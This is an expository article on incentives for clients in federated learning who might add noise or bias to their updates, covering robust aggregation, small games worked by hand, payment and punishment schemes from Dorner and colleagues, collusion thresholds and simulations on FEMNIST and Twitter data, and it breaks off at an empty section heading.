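# Incentives and best-response behaviour of adversarial clients in federated learning

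## Federated training and the clients who might distort it

Federated learning is a way of training one machine-learning model on data held by many parties. Each party, or client, keeps its data and sends a central server only an update, which is a list of numbers the server uses to change the model. The server combines the updates, adjusts the model and sends it out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They worked at Google and had phones in mind, because phones hold photos and typed messages that would help to train a model but that their owners may not want on someone else's computer.

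Because the server never sees the clients' private data, it cannot easily check whether an update was computed from them. A client with an incentive to send a different update can therefore do so. The strength of that incentive, and what the server can do to reduce it, depend on the details of the training round.

### One training round

A model is a long vector of parameters, and a loss function measures how badly it predicts. The gradient of the loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. The learning rate sets the size of the step. In the version that McMahan and colleagues describe, a round goes like this:

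1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current model.
2. Each of these clients computes an update from its own data and sends it back.
3. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and changes the model accordingly.

Two common protocols differ in step 2. In FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), each client computes one gradient and sends it to the server. In FedAvg (federated averaging), each client takes several gradient steps on its own copy of the model, and the server averages the resulting models. A client with 600 examples that uses batches of 10 and goes through its data five times takes 300 steps before sending its model to the server. If it went through its data once in a single batch, it would take one step, and FedAvg would be equivalent to FedSGD. The extra local steps reduce communication, which is the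 bottleneck when clients are phones on slow connections.

*Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known experiment on clients who add noise to their updates. The experiment simulates FedSGD, although people often describe its findings as being about federated averaging (FedAvg). The two names are easy to confuse because the server averages in both methods. The difference could matter because clients add noise to a single gradient in FedSGD but to the sum of many local steps in FedAvg. That sum is usually a longer vector, so an amount of noise that overwhelms a FedSGD update might barely change a FedAvg update.

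The server also chooses how to combine the clients' updates, for example by taking their mean or their median. Suppose three clients have equal amounts of data and the model has one parameter, so each update is a single number. If the updates are 1, 2 and 9, their mean is 4 and their median is 2. With the parameter at 10 and a learning rate of 0.5, using the mean moves the parameter to 8, while using the median moves it to 9.

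Suppose the third client can send any number. If it wants the mean to be 10, it sends 27, since 1 + 2 + 27 = 30. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved more generally that when the server computes a fixed weighted sum with nonzero weights, one client who knows the other updates can make the sum equal any vector. The median is much harder to move. Whether the third client sends 9 or 9 million, the median stays at 2, and sending smaller numbers can lower it only to 1. Real updates have many coordinates, and in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) define the coordinate-wise median for them, which takes the median of each coordinate separately.

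The median can also make the result worse. The third client may have reported 9 honestly because its data is unusual. In that case, 4 was the right answer for the three clients together, and the median discarded most of the third client's contribution.

### Why a client might distort its update

A firm that competes with the other clients may want their models to be worse than its own. A client whose data differ from the others' can exaggerate its update to pull the shared model towards those data. A client worried about what its update reveals can add random noise to it. A client that finds data or computation expensive can skip the work and send an update that takes little effort to produce.

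Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, cite earlier work on competition, privacy and the cost of gathering data as motives for distorting updates, and add the case of clients who care only about their own accuracy. This last case is surprising because these clients intend no harm. The server can't infer a client's motive from its update. In the generic training round that Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, a client may report its true update, a version perturbed for privacy or one chosen strategically, and the server receives a vector in every case.

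Competing firms do train models together. Nine pharmaceutical companies belong to a consortium that uses software from Apheris, a German firm (Apheris, *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, home page). Five of them (AbbVie, Astex Pharmaceuticals, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) have jointly fine-tuned OpenFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and of the molecules bound to them. They used more than 20,000 structures from their own drug programmes. Sneha S K (2025) covered the arrangement for Reuters in *Bristol Myers, Takeda to pool data for AI-based drug discovery*. AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have since joined AstraZeneca to train a second model to predict how small molecules bind to their protein targets.

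The rounds followed the FedAvg pattern. According to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*, each company took ten optimiser steps inside its own computing environment between aggregations, and a round could not finish until every company's update had arrived. The interval is a compromise because, according to Apheris' *Advancing protein prediction with Federated Learning on NVIDIA DGX Cloud*, averaging less often saves bandwidth but lets the clients' models drift apart.

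There is no sign that any member of the consortium has sent a distorted update. The members know one another, contracts settle who owns the resulting weights, and every company that takes part in a project receives the model, so each has an interest in making it good. The consortium is relevant here because it has the structure the theory assumes, in which rivals with private data train one shared model.

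### Byzantine and strategic clients

Most researchers studying bad updates assume a Byzantine client, which may send anything. The term comes from research on fault tolerance in distributed computing, where it covers broken machines as well as hostile ones. Yin and colleagues let such clients know the data and the learning algorithm, and let them collude. Researchers using this model don't consider what a Byzantine client gains. They assume it does the worst possible damage, regardless of the consequences for itself, and look for a way of combining updates that limits the damage.

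*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) measures how well an aggregation rule limits the damage from Byzantine clients. Its robustness coefficient is the highest value that the squared distance between the server's output and the average of the honest updates can reach, divided by the variance of the honest updates. With n clients of whom f are Byzantine, no rule has a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). For three clients, one of them Byzantine, that limit is 1, and the median stays within it on the updates 1, 2 and 9. If the 9 is Byzantine, the honest average is 1.5, and the median and both honest updates lie 0.5 from it. If the 1 is Byzantine, these distances are all 3.5. If the 2 is Byzantine, the median lies 3 from the honest average and each honest update lies 4 from it. Because the coefficient is relative to the variance of the honest updates, a Byzantine client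 can cause a larger error when honest clients' data are more varied.

There is also a limit on accuracy that adding clients does not remove. For a standard class of well-behaved problems, Yin and colleagues show that if each of m clients holds n examples and a fraction q of the clients is Byzantine, the error is at least of order q/√n + 1/√(nm). If n = 10,000 and q = 0.1, then, ignoring constants, both terms equal 0.001 with 100 clients. With 10,000 clients, the second term falls to 0.0001 but the first is still 0.001.

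A strategic client sends whichever update benefits it most. If it would lose more than it gains by distorting its update, it is honest, and the server doesn't need to detect or filter anything. Dorner and colleagues use this to try to make manipulation not worthwhile, whereas Byzantine methods try to make training withstand it. Guarantees for strategic clients can therefore be much stronger than worst-case guarantees, but they require more assumptions. They no longer hold if the analyst is wrong about what clients want or what they can send. For example, a fine won't deter a client that wants to damage the model and doesn't mind paying. A server can use both kinds of protection at once.

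### A game small enough to check by hand

To predict what strategic clients will do, we can model their choices as a game, which specifies the actions available to each client (its action space) and its reward for every combination of actions. Suppose two firms, A and B, train together, and each can either send its true update or add noise. (All the numbers here are invented.) If both are honest, each gets a model of quality 8. Noise from one firm lowers the quality of the other's model by 4. It doesn't harm the sender's own model, because the sender knows what it added and can subtract it. Each firm's reward is the quality of its own model minus half the quality of its rival's. In each cell below, A's reward comes first.

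| | B honest | B noisy |
|---|---|---|
| **A honest** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **A noisy** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

A client's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff when the other clients' actions stay fixed. If B is honest, A gets 4 from honesty and 6 from noise. If B is noisy, A gets 0 from honesty and 2 from noise. Noise is A's best response in both cases, and by symmetry it is also B's. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every client is playing a best response. The only one here is the bottom right cell, where both clients are noisy and each gets 2. Both would prefer the top left cell, where both are honest and each gets 4, but neither can reach it by changing only its own action.

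Payments can change this. A client's utility is its reward minus what it pays plus what it receives. Suppose a firm that adds noise must pay 3 to the other firm. This scheme is budget-balanced, meaning that net payments sum to zero and the server keeps nothing. Against an honest rival, a noisy firm now gets 6 − 3 = 3, less than the 4 it would get from honesty. Against a noisy rival, an honest firm gets 0 + 3 = 3, while a noisy one pays 3, receives 3 and stays at 2. Honesty is now the best response in both columns, so the top left cell is the only equilibrium. For this to hold, the fine must exceed 2, the amount a firm gains from noise when there is no fine. With a fine of 1, noise against an honest rival would still bring in 5, more than the 4 from honesty.

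A system is incentive compatible if no client can gain by deviating when all the others are honest. *SettleFL* (2026), a design for settling payments to federated clients on a blockchain, uses this exact form. In training on random data exactness is often too much to ask, so Chakarov and colleagues allow some slack. A protocol is ε-incentive compatible if, for every client and every alternative strategy,

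expected utility when honest ≥ expected utility when deviating − ε,

with all other clients honest on both sides. The two-firm game without fines is 2-incentive compatible, and with the fine of 3 it is incentive compatible outright.

A small ε doesn't guarantee that clients will behave honestly. If the fine is 1.9, a client with an honest rival gets 4.1 by adding noise and 4 by being honest, so the game is 0.1-incentive compatible. The client's best response is still to add noise, which halves the quality of the rival's model. Chakarov and colleagues therefore require both that a client lose little by being honest and that its best response be close to honesty. The definition of incentive compatibility also assumes that everyone else is honest, so it doesn't rule out a second equilibrium in which nobody is.

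Real action spaces are larger than two buttons. In much of the work on strategic clients, a client computes its true gradient g and sends

a·g + α·ξ,

where ξ is random noise with mean zero and a standard size. The scaling factor a exaggerates the gradient, the noise level α blurs it, and an honest client has a = 1 and α = 0. Dorner and colleagues study noise alone when they turn to gradient training, and Chakarov and colleagues allow both. This is still a tiny part of what a client could send, which is any vector whatever. A best response is only ever the best of the actions on the list, and a scheme that makes honesty optimal against noise may fail against some manipulation that nobody put there. Kim and colleagues build the restriction into their definitions: their worst-case measures refer to a stated "reference class" of deviations that the analyst considers feasible.

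### The LEAF datasets

Several of the experiments on these games use data from LEAF, an open collection of datasets for federated learning that Caldas, Duddu and colleagues (2018) introduced. They objected that researchers often took an ordinary dataset, such as the MNIST images of handwritten digits, and split it into artificial clients. LEAF instead splits each dataset along divisions that already exist in the data.

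| Dataset | Task | One client is | Clients | Examples | Mean per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | Recognise a handwritten digit or letter | One writer | 3,550 | 805,263 | 227 |
| Twitter (Sentiment140) | Judge the sentiment of a tweet | One Twitter user | 660,120 | 1,600,498 | 2.4 |
| Shakespeare | Predict the next character of text | One speaking role in a play | 1,129 | 4,226,158 | 3,743 |

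Dorner and colleagues use FEMNIST and Twitter, and Chakarov and colleagues use both of these and Shakespeare. The natural divisions in these datasets produce clients with different kinds and amounts of data. The number of examples per Shakespeare role has a standard deviation of 6,212, which is larger than the mean. The average Twitter client has only two or three tweets, so its gradient is noisy even when the client reports it honestly, which can make it harder to tell from a distorted one.

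None of these clients has a stake in the outcome. Neither the writers in FEMNIST nor the characters in the Shakespeare dataset gain anything when another client's model gets worse, so researchers who study incentives on LEAF have to define the rewards themselves.

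## Competing firms that estimate a shared average

Competing firms can also work together on a much simpler task than training a model, such as estimating an average. Suppose ten online shops each want to know how much the average customer in their region spends in a month. Each shop can estimate this from its own customers, and the average of the ten estimates is more accurate than any one of them. But the shops compete, so each also benefits when the others get the answer wrong. Dorner and colleagues model this as a single-round game, which is simple enough to work out best responses exactly.

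### The round and the reward

N clients want to estimate a true mean μ, which may be one number or a vector. Each client has a sample of n data points. The expected squared distance between its sample mean and μ is its local error,

σ²/n + σ*²,

where σ² is the variance of the data within a client and σ*² is the variance of the clients' own means around μ. The second term is there because one shop may attract richer customers than another, and a larger sample doesn't shrink it. To keep the arithmetic easy, let the local error be 1 and let N be 10 wherever no other number appears. A client working alone then has an expected squared error of 1, and the average of ten honest updates has an error of 0.1.

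The round has four steps:

1. Client i computes its sample mean x̄ᵢ and sends the update mᵢ = x̄ᵢ + αᵢξᵢ + bᵢ. The noise ξᵢ is random, with mean zero and an expected squared length of 1, and αᵢ is the noise level. The bias bᵢ is a deliberate shift. An honest client sets αᵢ and bᵢ to zero.
2. The server averages the N updates and sends the average m̄ to every client.
3. Each client takes its own update out of the average and puts its true sample mean in.
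4. Each client mixes this corrected average with its own sample mean, giving weight β to its own sample mean and 1 − β to the average. The result is its final estimate θᵢ.

The weight β is the client's defence against other people's distortions. At β = 0 it trusts the server's average completely, and at β = 1 it ignores the server. The client's reward is

Rᵢ = (average of ‖θⱼ − μ‖² over the other clients j) − λᵢ‖θᵢ − μ‖².

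A client gains from its rivals' errors and loses from its own, and λᵢ is the weight it gives to its own. If λ is 1 for every client, the rewards sum to zero, because each client's error lowers that client's reward by exactly as much as it raises the others' combined reward. The clients as a group then gain nothing from accuracy. If λ is 2, errors make the group worse off.

### Why the noise has no upper limit

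Suppose a shop's noise adds 30 to its update, which raises the average of the ten updates by 3. The shop knows this and subtracts 3 in the third step. Its rivals can't tell that the average they receive is 3 too high.

If nobody sends a bias and client i trusts the server, its expected squared error is

1/N + H, where H = (sum of αⱼ² over the other clients)/N².

The client's own noise level does not appear in the formula. If one of ten clients sets α = 3 and the rest are honest, its error stays at 0.1 while each rival's error rises to 0.1 + 9/100 = 0.19.

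The rivals can respond by raising β. The weight that minimises a client's error is H/(1 − 1/N + H). Against one client with α = 3, this weight is only 0.09 and lowers the error from 0.19 to 0.18. Against one with α = 30, it is 0.91 and lowers the error from 9.1 to 0.92. The best weight stays below 1 because even a very noisy average contains a little information about the other clients' data.

Because of that leftover trust, the game has no equilibrium with finite distortion. In such an equilibrium, every client would use its best β, which is below 1 whenever the noise and bias it faces are finite. But when its rivals' β is below 1, a client can always raise its reward by adding more noise, so it would not be playing a best response. Dorner and colleagues also prove this for clients that choose their actions at random. As the noise grows without limit, the server's average becomes worthless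 and every client's error approaches 1, the error it could get without taking part.

The proof covers only defences that take a weighted average of the two estimates. For vectors with three or more coordinates, there is no simple answer to which of all possible defences is best. Charles Stein showed in 1956 that even for someone estimating the mean of such vectors alone, another estimator has a lower expected squared error than the sample mean, whatever the true mean is.

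### What happens if the noise has a cap

Unlimited noise is not very realistic. Honest updates in this example typically lie about 1 from the true mean, and a client might hesitate to send one that lies 1,000 away. Dorner and colleagues therefore also solve the game with a cap A on the noise level and no bias. With a local error of 1, every client in equilibrium adds as much noise as the cap permits, gives its own data the weight A²/(N + A²), and ends up with the error

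(1 + A²)/(N + A²).

| Ten clients | Weight β on own data | Error of each client |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 0 | 0.10 |
| All strategic, noise cap 1 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| All strategic, noise cap 3 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Each works alone | 1 | 1.00 |

With a cap of 3, the clients lose almost half of what they could have gained by working together, though they still do better than alone. Whether this loss lowers their reward depends on λ. In a symmetric outcome, each client's reward is (1 − λ) times its error, so clients with λ = 2 get −0.1 if all are honest and −0.53 if all use α = 3. As in the two-firm game, they would all prefer the honest outcome, but none can bring it about alone. Clients with λ = 1 get zero either way, so the larger error harms only people outside the game, such as the firms' customers.

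For a fixed cap A, the equilibrium error shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number of clients N grows, as it does under full cooperation, but the constant can be large. With a hundred clients and a cap of 3, the error is 10/109, or about 0.092, compared with 0.01 if all clients are honest. As N grows, the ratio of the two errors approaches 1 + A², which is 10 for this cap.

### A charge for standing out

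The server can't observe anyone's noise, but it can see how far each update lies from the average. Dorner and colleagues use this distance as the measure of suspicion, and charge client i

C‖mᵢ − m̄‖²,

where C is the penalty weight. The server then hands each client's charge to the other N − 1 clients in equal shares. The payments sum to zero, and the server needs to know neither μ nor any client's noise level to calculate them.

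The idea comes from peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). They wanted to pay people for honest ratings when nobody can check a rating against the truth, so they scored each rater by how well the rating predicts another rater's report.

In an invented example, half of all films are good, 80% of viewers like a good film and 20% like a bad one. A viewer who liked a film can calculate a 68% chance that another viewer will like it, and a viewer who disliked it can calculate a 32% chance. The organiser converts each viewer's report into the matching probability, which serves as a forecast of another viewer's report. The payment is 1 minus the squared difference between the forecast and that other report, counting "liked" as 1 and "disliked" as 0. If the other viewer reports honestly, a viewer who liked the film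 expects 0.78 for saying so and 0.65 for lying, so honesty is a best response.

But if both viewers always report that they liked the film, each gets 0.90, which is more than honesty pays, and the reports carry no information. The charge on updates has a similar weakness. If all ten shops agreed to send the same number whatever their data, every distance from the average would be zero and nobody would pay. The action space in the mean-estimation game excludes this, because Dorner and colleagues assume that a client's bias is uncorrelated with the error in its sample mean, and a client that replaces its sample mean with an agreed number violates that assumption. In return, the organiser needs to know less than in the film example, where it had to know how common good films are.

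### How large the charge must be

The right C depends on what a client gains from adding noise and what it pays for doing so. Suppose client i adds noise at level α and the others trust the server.

- **Gain.** The noise enters the average divided by N, so it raises each rival's expected squared error by α²/N². This is also the increase in the client's reward.
- **Own charge.** The client's update moves by the full noise and the average moves by 1/N of it, so the gap between them contains (N − 1)/N of the noise. The charge rises by Cα²(N − 1)²/N².
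- **Refund.** The average has also moved away from everyone else's update, which raises each rival's charge by Cα²/N². Client i receives a share 1/(N − 1) of each of these N − 1 increases, or Cα²/N² in total.

The net cost of the noise is therefore Cα²((N − 1)² − 1)/N². It exceeds the gain of α²/N² when

C > 1/((N − 1)² − 1).

The threshold is 1/3 for three clients and 1/80 for ten. It falls quickly because a client in a large group has little influence on the average but still differs from it by nearly the full amount of its noise.

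For two clients the formula divides by zero, and no value of C works. The average of two updates lies halfway between them, so both clients are always equally far from it. They therefore owe each other the same amount, and the payments cancel however much noise either client adds. If the server keeps the charges instead of passing them on, the threshold for C is 1/(N − 1)², which is 1 for two clients. But honest clients then pay as well, since their samples differ by chance. Dorner and colleagues show that with two clients it is then worth joining only if λ > C + 1, which means each client would have to care more than twice as much about its own accuracy as about its rival's error.

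With three clients and α = 3, a client's gain from noise is 9/9 = 1 and its net cost is 3C. At C = 0.2 the net cost is 0.6, so the client comes out 0.4 ahead. At C = 0.5 the net cost is 1.5, so the client loses 0.5.

Both the gain and the cost are proportional to α², so the client's best response is either no noise or unlimited noise, unless the two cancel exactly. With three clients, the best response is unlimited noise when C is just below 1/3 and no noise when C is just above it. At exactly 1/3, every noise level gives the client the same payoff. A server that sets C slightly too low therefore gets no protection.

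The threshold depends only on the number of clients because the derivation assumes that every client values money and reward on the same scale, which economists call transferable utility. If a firm would instead pay 100 units of money for one unit of additional error among its rivals, the threshold for ten clients rises from 1/80 to 100/80 = 1.25. To calculate the threshold, the server would then have to know how much the firms want to hurt each other, and they have no reason to tell it.

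The threshold deters noise whatever the other clients do. If they put some weight on their own data, noise hurts them less, and the gain from adding it is smaller still. For bias, the proof holds only if the other clients are unbiased, so it does not rule out dishonest equilibria. Dorner and colleagues write that these exist and show that at least two clients would have to send biased updates in any of them. They still expect clients to choose honesty, because it is the obvious choice to coordinate on and because no other equilibrium gives the group a higher total reward when every λ is at least 1. At λ = 1 the second reason does not favour honesty, since the total is zero in every equilibrium.

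### Whether honest firms would join

A charge is of little use if it drives honest clients away. A firm that stays out keeps its data from its rivals, whose error rises from 1/10 to 1/9, but its own error rises from 0.1 to 1. With λ = 1 its reward is 0 if it joins and −0.89 if it doesn't. In general, Dorner and colleagues show that joining is worthwhile if there are more than two clients, the others join and are honest, and

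λ > N/(N − 1)².

This lower bound on λ is 0.75 for three clients and about 0.12 for ten. The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because the proof drops a small positive term. Keeping the term gives λ > 1/(N − 1)², or 0.25 for three clients and 0.012 for ten. Only a firm that cares almost exclusively about harming the others would decline to join.

This calculation uses the fact that an honest client's expected net payment is zero. Individual honest clients can still pay a lot. With ten honest clients, one whose sample mean lies at distance d from μ can expect to pay

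0.8C(d² − 1)

on balance. If its data are closer to the truth than the typical client's, it receives money, and if they are further away, it pays. The server can't distinguish an unusual sample from noise, so it charges for both.

Dorner and colleagues regard it as an ethical problem that clients would pay or receive money largely by luck. A client that knows its data are unusual might also stay away, and its data may be just what the others lack. This second problem doesn't arise in the model, which assumes that all clients draw their data in the same way and can't predict whether they are outliers. Dorner and colleagues recommend using such payments only among firms and keeping C as low as possible.

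### Coalitions

Keeping C low makes it easier for clients to collude. Dorner and colleagues have not proved that their scheme withstands collusion. They expect it to hold against small coalitions but not against those large enough to move the average towards their members, since each member would then pay less.

The same bookkeeping as before shows how large is too large. Suppose k of N clients agree on a secret random shift and all add it to their updates. They can subtract it from the server's average afterwards, and the outsiders can't. If the outsiders trust the server, the coalition loses money only when

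C > k²/(N(N − 2k)).

When k = 1, this is the threshold for a single client. The last column of the table gives an honest client's expected payment at each threshold when its sample mean differs from μ by 2 and all other clients are honest.

| Colluding clients out of ten | C must exceed | Payment by an honest client at distance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0125 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.067 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.225 | 0.54 |
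| 4 | 0.8 | 1.92 |
| 5 | no value is enough | – |

Deterring two colluding clients takes a penalty more than five times as heavy as deterring one, so a server that sets C just above 1/80 has no protection against a pair. To deter four colluders, the server must set C so high that an honest but unlucky client pays about twice what joining was worth to it. With five colluders, the honest and colluding halves of the group are equally far from the average, so their payments cancel, as they do for two clients. With six, the honest minority is farther from the average than the coalition is, so it pays the colluders.

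### Punishment without money

Firms may be unwilling to pay each other, or may have no agreed price for accuracy. Dorner and colleagues therefore propose a second scheme in which the server punishes a suspicious client by sending it a worse estimate. Instead of the average m̄, client i receives

m̄ + √C · ‖mᵢ − m̄‖ · εᵢ,

where εᵢ is fresh random noise with mean zero and an expected squared length of 1. A client that relies on this estimate has C‖mᵢ − m̄‖² added to its expected squared error, which is the charge from the first scheme in a different currency. It can't subtract the noise, because only the server knows εᵢ. Some methods against free-riding work in a similar way, giving a better model to clients that contribute more.

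Honest clients also receive some noise, because their sample means differ from the average. If everyone is honest, each client's best response is to put the weight β = C/(1 + C) on its own data, and its error is (1/N + C)/(1 + C). With ten clients and C = 0.025, the weight is 0.024 and the error is 0.12, not much worse than the 0.1 without the scheme.

A client that adds noise at level α now hurts its rivals in two ways. It makes the average less accurate, and it moves the average away from their updates, so that the server sends them noisier estimates too. Together these raise a rival's error by (1 − β)²(1 + C)α²/N², where β is the rival's weight. The sender's own error rises by (1 − β)²C(N − 1)²α²/N², where β is the sender's weight, and this costs it λ times as much in reward. If all clients use the same β below 1, the factors (1 − β)² cancel, and noise doesn't pay when

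C > 1/(λ(N − 1)² − 1).

With λ = 1 and ten clients the threshold is 1/80, as in the scheme with payments.

### The mistake in the theorem

The cancelling step contains a mistake. Dorner and colleagues state in their Theorem 5.2 that honesty is an equilibrium for every C above this threshold, with each client free to choose any β. Their proof compares the two effects of noise as if all clients used the same β. But a client that adds noise can also change its β, which makes the two factors differ. If it sets β = 1, it ignores what the server sends, so the server can't punish it and it can add unlimited noise.

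A client that deviates by ignoring the server is left with its own local error. With ten clients, λ = 1 and C = 0.025, its error rises from 0.12 to 1, a loss of 0.88. Noise at level 20 raises each rival's error by 3.9, so the client gains about 3 overall. A client can also ignore the server only partly. If it chooses the best β for each noise level, it starts to gain from deviating at α of about 6.7, where it gives its own data roughly half the weight.

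The scheme with payments doesn't have this flaw. A client there owes the charge whether or not it uses the server's estimate.

One way to repair the theorem is to limit β. If the other clients are honest and use their best weight C/(1 + C), noise doesn't pay as long as the client's own weight stays below

1 − 1/((N − 1)√(λC(1 + C))).

For ten clients with λ = 1, this gives:

| C | β must stay below | Error of each client if all are honest |
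|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.55 |

A heavier penalty still works when clients rely more on their own data, but it makes everyone's estimate worse. At C = 1, honest clients have an error of 0.55, slightly more than the 0.53 they would have with no punishment and a noise cap of 3. The trade-off is much smaller in larger groups. With 1,000 clients and C = 0.0001, the limit on β is about 0.90 and the honest error is 0.0011, compared with 0.001 without any punishment. Results for Byzantine clients show that errors this small are impossible when a fixed share of the clients is Byzantine. But the guarantee for strategic clients holds only if there is a limit to how far they can ignore the server.

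No value of C brings the limit up to 1, and the server cannot enforce the limit because each client mixes the two estimates on its own computer. A limit on noise would be more practical. In the example with ten clients and C = 0.025, no client gains by deviating if the noise level stays below 6.7, whatever β it chooses. Honest updates typically lie about 1 from the true mean, so a server could reject updates much further out and would rarely reject an honest one.

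## Measuring the gain from noise on handwriting and tweets

Dorner and colleagues prove that a charge on suspicious updates limits noise over many rounds of training, but their proof requires the loss function to be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl and has a single lowest point. Neural networks have much less regular loss functions, so the proof doesn't cover them. To see whether the charge also works for neural networks, they simulated the training of two small ones, one on handwriting and one on tweets, and measured how much clients would gain by adding noise and how much they would pay in charges.

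### The simulation

The handwriting comes from FEMNIST, and each writer is a client. Dorner and colleagues kept writers with very few images, so their dataset has 3,597 writers and 817,851 images, slightly more than the LEAF version. Their network has two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. Each layer has an array of weights and a vector of biases, so an update consists of eight blocks, with about 6.6 million numbers in total.

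Training follows FedSGD. In each round:

1. The server picks three writers at random.
2. Each of them computes a gradient from 90% of their images. The other 10% serve as test data.
3. Writers who are not honest add random noise to each of the eight blocks separately.
4. The server averages the three updates, giving more weight to writers with more images, and changes the model with a learning rate of 0.06.

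There are 10,650 rounds, so a writer takes part in 3 × 10,650/3,597, or about 8.9, of them.

A random third of the writers form group A and the rest form group B. All members of a group use the same noise level throughout training. In the main runs, group B is honest and the noise level of group A varies. The results are averages over ten runs.

The Twitter task works the same way, with Twitter users as clients. Its network has only two layers and takes its input from BERT, a language model that turns each tweet into a list of numbers. BERT's parameters stay fixed.

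The noise in each block has an expected squared length of α², regardless of how many numbers the block contains. At α = 9, each of the 32 biases in the first FEMNIST layer typically shifts by 1.6, while each of the 6.4 million weights in the largest block shifts by less than 0.004. Averaging over three updates and multiplying by the learning rate shrinks the noise to a fiftieth of its size before it reaches the model.

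The payments follow the scheme for mean estimation, but only among the three clients in a round, so each client's charge goes to the other two in equal shares. A client's measured reward is

final test loss − charges paid + shares of other clients' charges received.

The penalty weight C does not affect training, so Dorner and colleagues could record the distances during a run and compute the rewards for several values of C afterwards.

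The first term in this reward is the loss of the shared model, so the client gains when that model gets worse. It isn't penalized for ending up with the same worse model itself. This corresponds to λ = 0 in the mean-estimation game, which describes the most hostile client that the theory allows.

All clients end up with the same model, so noise raises a client's own loss as much as its rivals'. This means a client with λ = 1 would gain nothing from noise, even without a penalty, and a client with λ = 0.5 would gain half as much as the simulation reports. In the mean-estimation game, a client could protect itself by subtracting its own noise at the end, but that does not work well here because the other clients have computed their later gradients on the distorted model. The simulation is therefore a demanding test of the penalty, but it overstates how much a firm that also wants a good model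 would gain from noise.

### When noise stops paying

| | FEMNIST | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if all clients are honest | 86% | 68% |
| Rise in test loss from noise in group A | 0.042 at α = 9 | 0.079 at α = 5 |
| Penalty weights C | 0.00005 to 0.0002 | 0.0005 to 0.002 |
| 90% of honest clients pay less than | 0.006 at C = 0.0002 | 0.034 at C = 0.002 |

The test loss is cross-entropy, which rises when the model gives a lower probability to the right answer. An increase of 0.042 means that this probability falls by about 4% for a typical image, and an increase of 0.079 means a fall of about 8% for a typical tweet. The damage is therefore modest even when a third of the clients add heavy noise.

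Without a penalty, members of group A do better the more noise they add. As C rises, this advantage shrinks and then becomes a loss, and when the penalty is heavy enough, the best noise level is close to zero. On FEMNIST, even the lightest penalty in the table makes α = 9 worse than honesty. Dorner and colleagues conclude that their scheme is effective on "a standard non-convex federated learning benchmark".

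The values of C aren't comparable to the threshold of 1/3 for three clients in the mean-estimation game, though they are much smaller. In that game, both the charge and the damage were squared distances between estimates. Here the charge is a squared distance between gradients, and the damage is a change in test loss.

This also makes C hard to choose. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that the theory offers no strong candidate for non-convex problems. They found suitable values by trying several on clients whose noise they controlled, and the values they tried for Twitter were ten times those for FEMNIST. A server can't run that experiment on real clients. It would have to simulate the sabotage beforehand on similar data and hope that the results hold for the real clients' data.

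### Checking the penalty by hand

A rough calculation, not in the paper, gives nearly the same result. Suppose the three clients in a round have datasets of equal size and one of them adds noise at level α. Its net cost, by the formula from the mean-estimation game, is ((3 − 1)² − 1)/3² = 1/3 of Cα² per block.

With eight blocks and 8.9 rounds per writer, this comes to 23.7Cα² over the whole of training. But if other noisy writers are in the same round, they pay too, and some of their money goes to the first one. When a share p of all writers adds noise at the same level, the expected net payment of each is about

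23.7(1 − p)Cα².

In group A, p is 1/3, so each member pays about 16Cα² (15.8 before rounding).

| C | Net payment at α = 9 | Gain of 0.042 minus payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.042 |
| 0.00005 | 0.064 | −0.022 |
| 0.0001 | 0.128 | −0.086 |
| 0.0002 | 0.256 | −0.214 |

At this noise level, the penalty outweighs the gain once C exceeds about 0.00003. The same check isn't possible for Twitter, because Dorner and colleagues don't report how many users they included. The rounds allow at most 31,950 updates, so if they had used all 660,120 users in LEAF, at least 95% would never have taken part.

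The formula also helps explain the runs in which group B adds noise. Dorner and colleagues varied B's noise level while A was either honest or at α = 1, and varied A's while B was at α = 1. The results resemble those of the main runs, except that payments rise more slowly with noise in group B than in group A, and honest writers seem to receive a little money when the other group is noisy.

Group B contains two thirds of the writers, so most of a member's payments are with other members, and payments between equally noisy clients cancel. By the formula, each member pays about 8Cα², half as much as a member of group A would. If B uses α = 1 and C is 0.0002, an honest member of A can expect to receive about 0.003 in total. This income doesn't depend on what the member of A does, so it doesn't affect the incentive to add noise.

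### Clients with more data than the others

The calculation assumed datasets of equal size, but in the simulation the server gives more weight to writers with more images. This changes who pays but not the average payment.

Suppose a client holds a share w of the data in its round, and the other two are honest. The noise moves the average by w times its length, so the client's own update ends up (1 − w) times that length away from the average, and the other two updates end up w times that length away. The net cost per block is

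((1 − w)² − w²)Cα² = (1 − 2w)Cα².

When w = 1/3, this equals the earlier 1/3. It is zero when w = 1/2. When w is larger, it is negative, so the other clients pay the noisy one. If three writers have 300, 100 and 100 images, the first has a weight of 0.6 and receives 0.2Cα² per block for adding noise. A heavier penalty increases this payment.

In a simulation with thousands of writers and random rounds, such cases have little effect on the average. They could matter with only a few firms, where the same large firm might hold most of the data in every round. To avoid this, the server could train the model with the weighted average and calculate the charges with the plain average. The net cost of noise would then be 1/3 of Cα² per block for every client, although the same noise would still do more damage coming from a large client, which would need a higher C.

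### A third of the clients at once

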